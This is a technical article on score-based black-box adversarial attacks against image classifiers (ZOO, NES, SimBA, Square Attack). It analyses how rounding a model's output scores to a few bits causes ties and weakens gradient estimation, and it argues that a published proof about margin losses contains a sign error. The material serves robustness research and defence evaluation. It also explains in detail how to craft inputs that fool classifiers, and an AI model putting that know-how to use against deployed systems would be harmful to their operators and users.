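# Score-based black-box attacks on models whose outputs are quantised to a few bits

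## What a score-based attack reads, and what rounding the scores changes

An image classifier, usually a neural network, takes a picture and returns a number, called a score, for each class it knows. An adversarial example is a picture altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would notice little or no difference. In the white-box case, the attacker has the network's weights and can use them to compute which way to change each pixel. In the black-box case, the attacker can only send in pictures and read the outputs. In a score-based black-box attack, the attacker changes the picture a little, checks whether the scores have moved the right way, and continues from there. If the model's operator rounds the scores to a few bits, a small change to the picture often leaves them unchanged, and the attacker may no longer be able to tell which changes help.

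### Scores, limits and goals

Most classifiers produce their numbers in two stages. The last layer of the network gives each class $k$ a logit $z_k$, which can have any size and either sign. The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits into probabilities that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

"Score" here means either a logit or a softmax probability. Usage in the field is looser. Aithal and Li (2021), for example, call softmax probabilities "logits" in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*.

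The attacker works under a limit on distortion. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the altered picture $x'$ must satisfy $\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original. For $p = \infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$; for $p = 2$, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses $p = \infty$ with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Some attacks set no fixed limit and instead add the distortion to the quantity they minimise, looking for the smallest change that works.

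An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong class. A targeted attack has to make it pick a particular class $t$, which usually takes more queries. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) report in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that their method, SimBA, needed a median of 944 queries for untargeted attacks on ImageNet photographs and 7,038 for targeted ones.

A query is one input sent to the model together with the output it returns. Queries take time and often cost money. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image-screening service that charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries, so a million would cost at least $2,400. Researchers therefore set a query budget as well as a distortion limit. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs misclassified as the attacker wanted within both limits. Some instead report accuracy under attack,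 the share still classified correctly, where a high figure means the attack failed.

How hard the search is depends heavily on what the model returns. At one end the attacker gets a score for every class at full precision, typically as 32-bit floating-point numbers. At the other end the attacker gets only the predicted class, and has to use a hard-label attack. Ilyas and colleagues attacked the same ImageNet classifier under both conditions and needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the probabilities, against 2.7 million with the label alone. Rounded scores lie somewhere between. An operator who rounds each probability to a single bit reveals only whether it exceeds one half, which is roughly what a label reveals. (Some services withhold information differently, by returning precise scores for a few top classes and nothing for the rest. That cuts the number of scores and leaves their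 precision alone.)

### The loss the attacker computes

To compare two pictures, the attacker condenses the returned scores into one number, the loss, and tries to lower it. Two losses account for most of the work on this subject. Write $y$ for the true class. The cross-entropy loss uses the probability of a single class:

- targeted: $L = -\log p_t$
- untargeted: $L = \log p_y$

The untargeted version is the usual cross-entropy of the true class with its sign reversed, because the attacker wants that cross-entropy to rise.

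The margin loss compares two classes:

- targeted: $L = \max_{i \neq t} \log p_i - \log p_t$
- untargeted: $L = \log p_y - \max_{i \neq y} \log p_i$

The margin loss drops below zero when the attack has succeeded. It is also called the C&W loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who compared several candidate losses in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The version most later work took from them uses logits, which a black-box attacker may not get. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used logarithms of the probabilities instead. Since $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the second term is the same for every class, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. This holds for exact scores but generally fails for rounded ones. Chen and colleagues call the logarithm essential to their attack, because a well-trained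 network often gives one class nearly all the probability and the logarithm reduces that dominance.

Other attacks use slightly different formulas. The benchmark *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) defines the margin as a difference of probabilities, without logarithms. SimBA's untargeted attack lowers $p_y$ itself, and it accepts the same steps as it would with cross-entropy because the logarithm preserves order. For Square Attack, the survey *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) gives a margin loss for the untargeted version and $-z_t + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$, which is cross-entropy written in logits, for the targeted one. Two results for Square Attack on rounded scores may therefore concern different losses.

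### Two ways to search

A finite-difference attack estimates the gradient of the loss, that is, the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and then moves the picture downhill. ZOO does this one pixel value at a time. For value $i$ it queries the picture twice, with that value raised by $h$ and lowered by $h$, and computes

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}, \qquad h = 0.0001,$$

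where $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. It then shifts value $i$ against the slope, using a standard optimiser to set the size of the shift. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one complete gradient would take 536,406 queries. ZOO avoids that by updating 128 values at a time.

The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues (the letters stand for natural evolution strategies) disturbs all the pixels at once. It draws $n$ random noise patterns $u_j$, queries the picture with each pattern added and subtracted, and averages:

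$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl[ L(x + \sigma u_j) - L(x - \sigma u_j) \bigr] u_j, \qquad x \leftarrow \Pi\bigl(x - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(\hat g)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips the result back inside the distortion limit. The update uses only the sign of each slope. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, economise further. They query the current picture and one disturbed copy, and estimate

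$$\hat g = b\, \frac{L(x + \beta u) - L(x)}{\beta}\, u,$$

with $u$ a random direction of length 1, $\beta$ a small step and $b$ a scale factor. They also search over a smaller image, which a decoder enlarges to full size. Compared with ZOO, this cut the mean number of queries by at least 93% on three image collections.

Random-search attacks do without the gradient. The attacker proposes a change $\delta$ and keeps it if the loss falls:

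$$x \leftarrow x + \delta \ \text{ if } L(x + \delta) < L(x), \ \text{ otherwise } x \text{ stays as it is}$$

In each round, SimBA draws one direction without replacement from a set of mutually perpendicular directions, such as single pixel values or low-frequency wave patterns, and tries adding a step of fixed size along it. If the probability of the true class does not fall, the attack tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it drops the direction. Because the directions are perpendicular and never repeat, the total distortion after $T$ rounds with step size $s$ is at most $s\sqrt{T}$.

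The $p = \infty$ version of *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposes a square patch at a random position and moves each colour channel inside it to one edge of the distortion limit. The patches shrink on a fixed schedule, and the algorithm keeps a patch only if the new loss is strictly lower than the best so far.

NES, SimBA and Square Attack are several years old but are still used. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) run them inside an image generator.

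The two families use the scores differently, which matters once the scores are coarse. A finite-difference attack makes a tiny probe and needs the size of the resulting change in the loss, or at least a reliable sign after averaging. A random-search attack makes large changes to the input and only has to compare two losses and find the smaller. On ImageNet, the single-pixel form of SimBA changes a colour value by 0.2, which is 2,000 times ZOO's probe of 0.0001.

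### Rounding to b bits

Guo and colleagues list one "mild assumption" behind SimBA, that the model returns continuous-valued confidence scores. Rounding removes it. The simplest scheme is a uniform quantiser, which spaces its permitted values evenly. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ of them, and on the range 0 to 1 the quantiser is

$$Q_b(p) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\bigl((2^b - 1)\,p\bigr)}{2^b - 1}$$

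Neighbouring permitted values differ by the quantisation step, $1/(2^b - 1)$. The quantisation residue, the rounded score minus the true one, is at most half a step in either direction.

| Bits | Permitted values | Quantisation step | Largest residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.067 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

Take a classifier with four classes that assigns a picture the probabilities 0.62, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.03.

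| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 8 bits | 0.620 | 0.271 | 0.078 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 4 bits | 0.600 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.933 |
| 2 bits | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rounding to 8 bits barely changes the vector. At 4 bits, class D's score rounds to 0, and the scores no longer add up to 1. An attacker targeting class D would see its score stay at 0 until its true probability passed half a step, which is 0.033 at 4 bits and 0.167 at 2 bits. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the attack's code also needs a convention for handling it in both losses. Rounding affects the two leading classes, A and B, less. The margin between them, measured as a difference of log-probabilities, is 0.83 for the true scores, 0.81 at 4 bits and 0.69 at 2 bits.

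The 2-bit score for class A stays at 0.667 until its true probability drops below 0.5, so different pictures along the way return the same score for A. Two inputs tie when they return the same rounded score or loss. Rounding can also make two classes tie. At 2 bits, true probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40 both become 0.333, and the attacker can't tell which class the model predicted unless the service reports it separately.

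The table applies to probabilities. Logits have no fixed range, so an operator who rounds them must first choose one, and a wider range makes each rounding step larger. Two studies that both report four-bit scores can therefore use quite different step sizes.

### Three places to round

A system can round at the input, inside the network or at the output, and each has its own effect on an attack.

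Rounding the input reduces the number of values a pixel can take. Chen and colleagues mention one such method, feature squeezing, which reduces a picture's colour depth to detect adversarial examples. Ordinary 8-bit image files also round pixel values, but less coarsely, to steps of 0.0039. A probe that changes a single value by 0.0001 would therefore usually disappear when the attacker saved the file, however precise the returned scores were.

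Rounding inside the network means storing the weights and intermediate results as small integers, which developers do mainly to save memory and computing time. This changes the classifier itself, so the integer network may assign a picture to a different class and may have different adversarial examples. An attack can therefore become harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the precision of the returned scores.

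The scores are rounded after the network has computed them, so rounding doesn't change the network, its decision boundaries or its adversarial examples. It only gives the attacker coarser scores. Aithal and Li tested this case by rounding a network's 32-bit outputs to 8, 4 and 2 bits.

Many studies change several of these at once. A network converted to 8-bit arithmetic commonly takes 8-bit pixels, multiplies them by 8-bit weights and passes the softmax function logits that can take only a limited set of values. If an attack on such a network fails, the failure alone does not show which stage caused it.

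Rounding the output scores should, on its own, make the attack harder. When Aithal and Li sent random probes of size 0.001 to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the score they tracked changed by 0.0002 on average. That is about a twentieth of the quantisation step at 8 bits, and less than a thousandth of the step at 2 bits. But an attacker can send thousands of queries, take larger steps or choose another loss, so these figures don't settle whether rounding the scores, without changing the input or the network, stops the search, slows it or does neither.

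## When two queries return the same score

A finite-difference attack gets its direction from the difference between two scores, so two queries that return the same score give it no direction. Aithal and Li remark that under coarse rounding, the slope NES computes from a pair of queries is "quite often" zero. How often this happens depends on how much the true score changes between the two queries relative to the quantisation step.

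### The chance that a small change shows

The quantiser switches from one permitted value to the next at a threshold halfway between them. If the quantisation step is $D$, the thresholds lie at $D/2$, $3D/2$ and so on. Suppose the true score moves a distance $d$, from $s$ to $s + d$. The rounded score changes only if there is a threshold in between. If $s$ is equally likely to be anywhere in its rounding interval, which has width $D$, then

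$$P(\text{rounded score changes}) = \min\left(\frac{d}{D},\, 1\right)$$

Otherwise the two queries tie. For $d$ up to $D$, any change that appears is one whole step, so the average rounded change is $(d/D) \times D = d$, the same as the true change. Under this assumption rounding does not bias the measured change, but it replaces many small changes with a few large jumps.

Besides the CIFAR-10 network, Aithal and Li measured $d$ for a small MNIST network (handwritten digits) and for Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, both on unaltered validation images. They added and subtracted a random pattern of size $\beta$ and recorded the difference between the tracked class's two resulting softmax scores. The last three columns below show their mean change divided by the quantisation step.

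| Network | Probe size β | Mean change in score | Changes at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 5.1% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.13% | 0.0075% | 0.0015% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.00001 | 0.00000005 | 0.0013% | 0.000075% | 0.000015% |

On CIFAR-10, about one pair in 20 would show a difference at 8 bits and one in 1,667 at 2 bits. When a difference did appear at 2 bits, it would be 0.333, or 1,667 times the true change. For Inception-v3, only one pair in 78,000 would show a difference even at 8 bits, but the probe in that row was a hundred times smaller than in the other two. If the score changes roughly in proportion to the probe, a probe of 0.001 would bring Inception-v3 level with MNIST, at about one pair in 800.

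The changes are also much more uneven than the means suggest. On CIFAR-10 the median change was 0.00000003, several thousand times smaller than the mean, so half of the probes had less than a one in 130,000 chance of producing a visible difference at 8 bits. On MNIST the median was $10^{-21}$. A few pictures whose scores respond strongly account for nearly all of the mean, and on most pictures an attacker starting out would see no change.

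The ties are also not independent. The two pictures in each NES pair lie on opposite sides of the current picture, one scoring a little above $s$ and the other a little below, so their returned scores differ only if there is a threshold close to $s$. Every pair around that picture therefore depends on the distance from $s$ to the same threshold. If no probe can move the score that far, all the pairs tie, and drawing more noise patterns of the same strength won't help. The estimated gradient is then zero, so the picture doesn't change and the next round begins from the same score.

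*On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimates a gradient by comparing the current picture's score with the scores of 20 perturbed copies. Suppose each copy moves the score by 0.0002, some up and some down, and the service rounds to 8 bits. At least one comparison then shows a difference in only about 10% of estimates, because all 20 share a starting score, which has to lie within 0.0002 of a rounding threshold on either side. If the comparisons were independent, the figure would be 65%.

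### Scores that round to zero

The formula assumes that scores are spread evenly over their rounding intervals, but the scores of the classes an attacker usually targets are not. Aithal and Li measured the average score of a class other than the top one as 0.001 on CIFAR-10, 0.0004 on MNIST and 0.0003 on Inception-v3. CIFAR-10 has nine such classes, so its top class must average about 0.99. In an appendix, Aithal and Li take one divided by the number of classes as typical, which would be 0.1 for CIFAR-10, a hundred times the average they measured.

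At 8 bits, any score below 0.00196 rounds to zero, and the average non-top score on CIFAR-10 is about half that. At lower precision, the average alone is enough to show how common zeros are. The threshold for rounding to zero rises to 0.033 at 4 bits and 0.167 at 2 bits. Scores cannot be negative, so if the non-top scores have a mean of 0.001, at most 3% of them can reach the 4-bit threshold and at most 0.6% can reach the 2-bit threshold. At least 97% of them therefore round to zero at 4 bits, and over 99% at 2 bits.

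For a score of 0.001, the table's 5% is too high. The nearest threshold at 8 bits is 0.00096 away, nearly five times the mean change, so two queries whose scores differ by that mean are certain to tie. The 5% is also too high for an untargeted attack on a confident prediction, where the true class's score starts in the top interval. The model returns exactly 1 for that class until its unquantised probability falls below 0.998 at 8 bits, 0.967 at 4 bits or 0.833 at 2 bits.

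A target score of zero causes a further problem for cross-entropy, because $-\log 0$ is infinite. If both queries return zero, the attack's code has to subtract infinity from infinity. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives "not a number" for this, and averaging it with the other pairs spoils the whole gradient estimate. The usual repair is a floor $c$, a small positive number that replaces any smaller score:

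$$L = -\log \max(p_t,\, c)$$

With a floor, two zeros give the same finite loss, so the code now runs. The pair is still a tie, though, and contributes nothing.

The floor $c$, which the programmer chose to keep the code from crashing, has a larger effect when one score of the pair rounds to zero and the other does not. The computed slope then depends mainly on $c$. Suppose the true target scores are 0.0018 and 0.0021, whose logarithms differ by 0.15. At 8 bits the service returns 0 and 0.0039. The attacker computes a difference of 17.5 with $c = 10^{-10}$, 63.5 with $c = 10^{-30}$, and 0.69 with a floor of half a quantisation step.

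How much harm this does depends on the attack. NES averages the slopes from its pairs before taking the sign of each entry. Every pair that crosses from zero to the first permitted value gets a slope of the same exaggerated size, so the exaggeration scales the average without changing its signs. A random-search attack only compares losses, and a floor below the first permitted value doesn't change their order. ZOO and AutoZOOM are more vulnerable because they minimise a weighted sum of the loss and the distortion, and a jump of 17.5 in the loss can far outweigh the distortion term. Between jumps the loss is flat, but the attacker can still compute the distortion exactly, so the only remaining slope pulls the picture back towards the original. If such an attack starts at the original picture and every pair ties, no slope moves it away.

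The discussion so far concerns a loss that uses only the target's score. A margin loss also uses the leading class's score, and Aithal and Li argue that this is enough to keep the attack working, a disputed claim that the next section discusses. Some margin losses avoid the logarithm and so need no floor. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, use the difference between the two largest probabilities. Two queries can still tie under this loss, because at 2 bits any leading probability above 0.833 and runner-up below 0.167 give a difference of exactly 1.

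### Why confident scores barely move

The softmax function explains both the small scores and the tiny median changes. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_k} = p_k (1 - p_k), \qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_j} = -p_k\, p_j \quad (j \neq k)$$

The softmax score $p_k$ has derivative $p_k(1-p_k)$ with respect to its own logit and $-p_k p_j$ with respect to the logit of another class $j$. Both derivatives are close to zero when $p_k$ is close to 0, and also when it is close to 1, since every other $p_j$ is then close to 0. Suppose a probe raises one class's logit by 0.1. If that class's probability is 0.5, its score rises by about 0.025, more than six quantisation steps at 8 bits. If the probability is 0.001, the score rises by about 0.0001, a fortieth of a step. The logit changes by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the softmax function shrinks the change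 much more before the service rounds the score.

With exact scores, the attacker can undo the flattening by taking the logarithm. The derivative of $\log p_k$ with respect to $z_k$ is $1 - p_k$, which is close to 1 for a small score, so a logit change of 0.1 changes the logarithm by about 0.1 however unlikely the class is. ZOO uses the logarithm for this reason, as do Zhao and colleagues. But the service rounds the scores after the softmax and before the attacker takes the logarithm. If it rounds both 0.0010 and 0.0011 to zero, the attacker cannot distinguish them by applying any function to the returned score.

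It helps to measure the distance to the first visible change in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With two classes this is simply the difference between their logits. A score rounded to $b$ bits leaves its end values, 0 and 1, only when the log-odds lie between plus and minus

$$\log\bigl(2(2^b - 1) - 1\bigr)$$

which is 6.2 at 8 bits, 3.4 at 4 bits and 1.6 at 2 bits. A target with a probability of 0.001 has log-odds of −6.9. An attack that used only this score would have to gain 0.7 without guidance at 8 bits, 3.5 at 4 bits and 5.3 at 2 bits. At 8 bits that is a short blind stretch. At 2 bits it is most of the way to success, since a target that reaches log-odds of zero has half of the total probability and is already level with or ahead of every other class.

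### Rounding logits instead

An operator who returns logits can round those. TensorFlow's *quantization spec*, the documentation of a widely used scheme for 8-bit networks, gives the conversion

$$\text{real value} = (\text{8-bit integer} - \text{zero point}) \times \text{scale}$$

The scale is the quantisation step. If the 256 integers cover logits from −10 to 10, the step is $20/255$, or 0.078. The zero point is the integer that represents zero, and it need not be in the middle of the integer range. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* notes that an off-centre zero point can gain up to one extra bit of precision. For example, logits from 0 to 20 would also get a step of 0.078, whereas a range forced to be symmetric about zero would leave half the integers unused and double the step.

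Rounded logits have evenly spaced steps, so a given change in a logit is equally likely to alter the rounded value whether the class is probable or improbable. The table compares the two kinds of rounding at 8 bits for a probe that moves one logit by 0.01. It assumes that logits range from −10 to 10 and that the unrounded value is equally likely to fall anywhere within its rounding interval.

| Probability of the class | Resulting change in probability | Shows in the rounded probability | Shows in the rounded logit |
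|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 64% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 23% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.25% | 13% |

In the last row, the rounded probability does worse than 0.25%, because a score of 0.001 is too far from a rounding threshold for the change to show. The two columns are equal where $p(1-p)$ equals one divided by the logit range, which here is at a probability of about 0.05 or 0.95. Rounded probabilities reveal more between those values, and rounded logits reveal more outside them. The crossing points are the same for any number of bits, because both rounding steps shrink by the same factor. A targeted attack on a confident classifier starts well outside this range, so at equal precision logits initially reveal more to the attacker than probabilities do.

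The attacker also sees fewer ties if the service rounds the logits and then computes exact probabilities from them. Every probability depends on every logit, so a change in any one rounded logit alters the target's score. If ten rounded logits each had an independent 13% chance of changing, the target's probability would change in about three probes out of four. Many of those changes would come from other classes' logits and reveal little about the target's own.

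### Larger moves

The tie probability falls as $d$ grows, and random-search attacks make much larger moves than ZOO, whose probe changes one colour value by 0.0001. In the ImageNet tests of Andriushchenko and colleagues, Square Attack could change each colour value by up to 0.05 from the original, so a new square can move a value from one edge of the limit to the other, a change of 0.1. The first squares cover 5% of the picture. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is 50 by 50 pixels, or 7,500 colour values, all of which may change at once.

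Andriushchenko and colleagues do not report how far a single square moves the scores, but their query counts allow a rough estimate. On ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, half of the successful untargeted attacks took 11 queries or fewer. Suppose the true class starts at a probability of 0.7, roughly the average top score that Aithal and Li's figures imply for Inception-v3, and falls to 0.5 in ten moves, an average of 0.02 per move. At 8 bits, that is about five quantisation steps, so nearly every such move would change the returned score. At 4 bits the chance of a change would be 30%, and at 2 bits 6%. These figures are rough, but the 2-bit one is still a hundred times the 0.06% for small probes on CIFAR-10.

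Some attacks succeed without using the scores. Square Attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes, and on VGG-16, another ImageNet network, its successful attacks took a median of one query. In at least half of them, the stripes alone were enough, so rounding the scores could not have affected the result.

On harder images, however, which took up to 500 iterations, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the loss fell gradually and few single squares lowered it by much. With a budget of 10,000 iterations, the schedule also halves the area of the squares eight times, to about 3 by 3 pixels, which makes ties more likely. But as the attack nears success, the leading probabilities move away from 0 and 1 into a range where the softmax function responds more strongly, which makes ties less likely. Large moves also do not guarantee success in practice. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) reports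 that both ZOO and Square Attack underperform on quantised hardware, though such networks also round their internal values.

The effect of a tie depends on the acceptance rule. Square Attack accepts a square only if the loss is strictly lower, so it discards a tied square even if the true loss fell. SimBA loses more, since after two ties in a row it has used two queries and also discards the direction. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) writes the general random-search rule with "less than or equal to zero" in place of "less than zero". With exact scores the two versions hardly ever differ. With rounded scores, the strict version leaves the image unchanged until a single move crosses a threshold, while the looser one accepts every tied move, so the image drifts.

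## Why a margin loss may succeed where cross-entropy fails

Ties affect some losses more than others. Aithal and Li argue that under coarse rounding, attacks with cross-entropy stop working, while attacks with the margin loss "still work well". If they are right, rounding is a weak defence, because margin losses are common. *Random Logit Scaling* treats them as the representative objective of score-based attacks. Aithal and Li's conclusion may hold in many cases, but their proof contains a sign error and, once corrected, no longer supports it.

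### The published proof

Aithal and Li mainly study another defence, which adds random Gaussian noise to every returned score. They argue that the noise works because it often reverses the sign of the estimated slope, which sends the attacker in the wrong direction. In Lemma 2, they state that rounding to 2 or more bits produces an error with very little variance and therefore does not stop black-box attacks. They leave out 1-bit rounding, which they equate with returning only a label.

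The proof uses AutoZOOM with a targeted margin loss. Let $p_m$ be the highest score among the non-target classes and $p_t$ the target's score, both for the current picture. Let $p_m'$ and $p_t'$ be the same scores for the disturbed copy. If the service adds an error $v$ to each score, the attacker computes this change in the loss:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_m'}{p_m} - \log\frac{p_t'}{p_t} + \log Z_1 + \log Z_2$$

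$$Z_1 = \frac{1 + v_m'/p_m'}{1 + v_m/p_m}, \qquad Z_2 = \frac{1 + v_t/p_t}{1 + v_t'/p_t'}$$

The first two terms of $\Delta$ are the true change, and the last two come from the errors. With random noise, the error terms are positive or negative by chance and often outweigh the true change.

For rounding, the proof considers only $Z_2$. It assumes that both target scores round to the same value $q$, takes the errors to be $v_t = p_t - q$ and $v_t' = p_t' - q$, and obtains

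$$Z_2 = \frac{2 - q/p_t}{2 - q/p_t'}$$

Nothing in this expression is random. Aithal and Li conclude that $Z_2$ has zero variance and that rounding cannot stop the attack.

### Correcting the sign

In the formula for $Z_2$, $v$ is the amount the service adds to the true score. Rounding replaces $p_t$ with $q$, so it adds $q - p_t$, and the proof has this the wrong way round. Aithal and Li do not give the corrected calculation, but it is short:

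$$1 + \frac{q - p_t}{p_t} = \frac{q}{p_t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Z_2 = \frac{q/p_t}{q/p_t'} = \frac{p_t'}{p_t}$$

The error term $\log Z_2$ is therefore $+\log(p_t'/p_t)$, while the target's part of the true change is $-\log(p_t'/p_t)$. They cancel exactly. The same substitution in $Z_1$, with $q_m$ and $q_m'$ for the rounded leading scores, leaves

$$\Delta = \log\frac{q_m'}{q_m}$$

If the leading score ties as well, $\Delta$ is zero, and the margin loss gives the attacker no more direction than cross-entropy does.

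A 3-bit example shows the effect of the sign. Scores are rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/7, so when the target's true score rises from 0.22 to 0.24, the returned score stays at 2/7. The rise in the true score lowers the margin loss by 0.087. With the published sign, $\log Z_2$ lowers it by a further 0.143, so the attacker would see a total fall of 0.230 even though the returned score is unchanged. With the corrected sign, the fall is zero.

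The corrected substitution also agrees with Aithal and Li's remark that cross-entropy often produces a zero slope, since it gives a slope of zero whenever the two target scores tie. The published sign would give cross-entropy a non-zero slope there too. Aithal and Li concede that cross-entropy fails, and the rounding error is equally deterministic under both losses, so determinism cannot explain why the margin loss would succeed.

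Their signal-to-noise ratio makes rounding look far milder than random noise, even when rounding leaves the attacker measuring no slope at all. The ratio is the square of the true slope divided by the mean square of the error. When both queries return the same rounded cross-entropy, the estimated slope is zero, so the error is minus the true slope and the ratio is 1. For random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on their CIFAR-10 network, they calculate a ratio of −34 decibels, or about 0.0004.

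Rounding error is in one respect worse for the attacker than random noise, because repeating a query to a service that only rounds returns the same number each time. With random noise, the attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. When Aithal and Li tried this on CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.0001, a thousand repeats raised AutoZOOM's success rate from 42% to 54%.

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) also shows that a defence can stop a margin-loss attack without randomness. The method adjusts the logits so that, within fixed intervals, the margin loss appears to rise when it is falling. Under an untargeted Square Attack with 2,500 queries per image, a CIFAR-10 network kept 80.59% accuracy with the defence and 0.09% without it. Lemma 2 therefore cannot be used to infer a lack of protection from a lack of randomness. The result is not evidence that rounding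 protects a network, because this defence misdirects the attacker instead of rounding.

The published formula is also misleading where rounding is most severe. If both target scores round to zero, it gives $Z_2 = 1$, which implies no error, even though the attacker would be taking the logarithm of zero. Replacing zero with a floor makes the target's part of the loss constant, so only the leading score can change the margin.

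### A second score to watch

The margin loss still has an advantage because it can change when either of two scores crosses a rounding threshold, whereas targeted cross-entropy changes only when the target's score does. The table shows three pictures from an attack at 3 bits. All losses use natural logarithms.

| | First picture | Second picture | Third picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading score, true | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
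| Leading score, returned | 5/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| Target score, true | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Target score, returned | 2/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 |
| Cross-entropy from true scores | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| Cross-entropy from returned scores | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Margin loss from true scores | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Margin loss from returned scores | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Between the first and second pictures, the leading score drops below the threshold at 0.643, which improves the margin loss but leaves cross-entropy unchanged. Between the second and third, neither score crosses a threshold, so neither loss changes even though the attack has made progress.

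Assume each score is equally likely to lie anywhere in its rounding interval, independently of the other. The first move would then change the target's returned score 14% of the time and at least one of the two scores 38% of the time. The margin loss therefore produces fewer ties than cross-entropy but doesn't eliminate them.

At 2 bits, the thresholds lie at 0.167, 0.5 and 0.833. Suppose the target class's score starts near 0, the leading class's score starts near 1, and they meet at 0.5. Before the attack succeeds, the target's score crosses only the threshold at 0.167, so cross-entropy visibly improves once. The leading score crosses only the threshold at 0.833. The margin loss depends on both scores, so it can visibly improve twice. By comparison, the margin that Zhao and colleagues define for label-only attacks takes just two values, one for failure and one for success.

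The returned value of the leading score also tends to change sooner than that of the target score. For the average CIFAR-10 scores, the table compares how far, in log-odds, the leading score must fall before its returned value drops below 1 and how far the target score must rise before its returned value exceeds 0.

| Bits | Leading score, starting at 0.991 | Target score, starting at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
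| 8 | 0 (already visible) | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

At 4 and 2 bits, neither loss gives an attack on this average image useful feedback at first, but the margin loss starts to do so about 2.2 units earlier than cross-entropy. The attack goes longer without feedback on images that the model classifies more confidently.

Lowering the leading class's logit also moves the leading score further than the target's. The other classes gain the lost probability in proportion to their current scores, so the target gains a fraction $p_t/(1-p_m)$ of it, which is one ninth with the CIFAR-10 averages.

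This sharing can mislead the attacker, because the leading class may lose probability to a class other than the target. Suppose the leading score falls from 0.66 to 0.62 as before, but the target's score also falls, from 0.24 to 0.22, and a third class rises from 0.10 to 0.16. The returned margin again drops from 0.92 to 0.69, so a random-search attack would accept the change, even though the true margin has risen slightly, from 1.01 to 1.04.

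The margin loss gets its advantage from using a second returned score, and an attacker can get the same advantage with cross-entropy. Rounded probabilities need not add up to 1, so the attacker can divide the target's returned score by the sum of all the returned scores before taking the logarithm. In the three-picture example, suppose the remaining two classes score 0.08 and 0.04 for the first picture, and 0.09 and 0.05 for the second. The returned scores then sum to 8/7 for the first picture and 7/7 for the second. This version of cross-entropy falls from 1.39 to 1.25, although the target's returned score stays at 2/7.

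### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack gains less from the margin loss than a targeted one, because untargeted cross-entropy already depends on the true class's score, which is the highest until the attack succeeds. If the leading class in the three-picture example is the true class and the attacker accepts any other, the first move lowers both the returned $\log p_y$ and the returned margin by 0.22. The margin loss adds information only when the runner-up's score crosses a quantisation threshold, and on a confident prediction that score often starts at zero.

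With exactly two classes, the margin loss has no advantage over cross-entropy, even in a targeted attack. The two scores sum to 1 and the rounding thresholds are symmetric about one half, so both returned scores change at the same time. The margin loss can therefore help only when there are at least three classes, and it helps most when the probability lost by the leading class is spread over many others.

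At full precision, the choice of loss makes little difference to untargeted attacks. Chen, Huang and colleagues ran Square Attack with three losses on two networks that had been trained on adversarial examples but had no defence on their outputs. The table gives accuracy under attack after 2,500 queries, where lower is better for the attacker.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
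| Margin of logits | 69.67% | 51.12% |
| Margin of probabilities | 69.38% | 50.59% |
| Cross-entropy | 71.17% | 52.84% |

Cross-entropy did worst on both networks, but by at most 2.3 percentage points. If the gap between untargeted losses is much larger on rounded scores, the cause is therefore probably the rounding or how the attack's code handles it.

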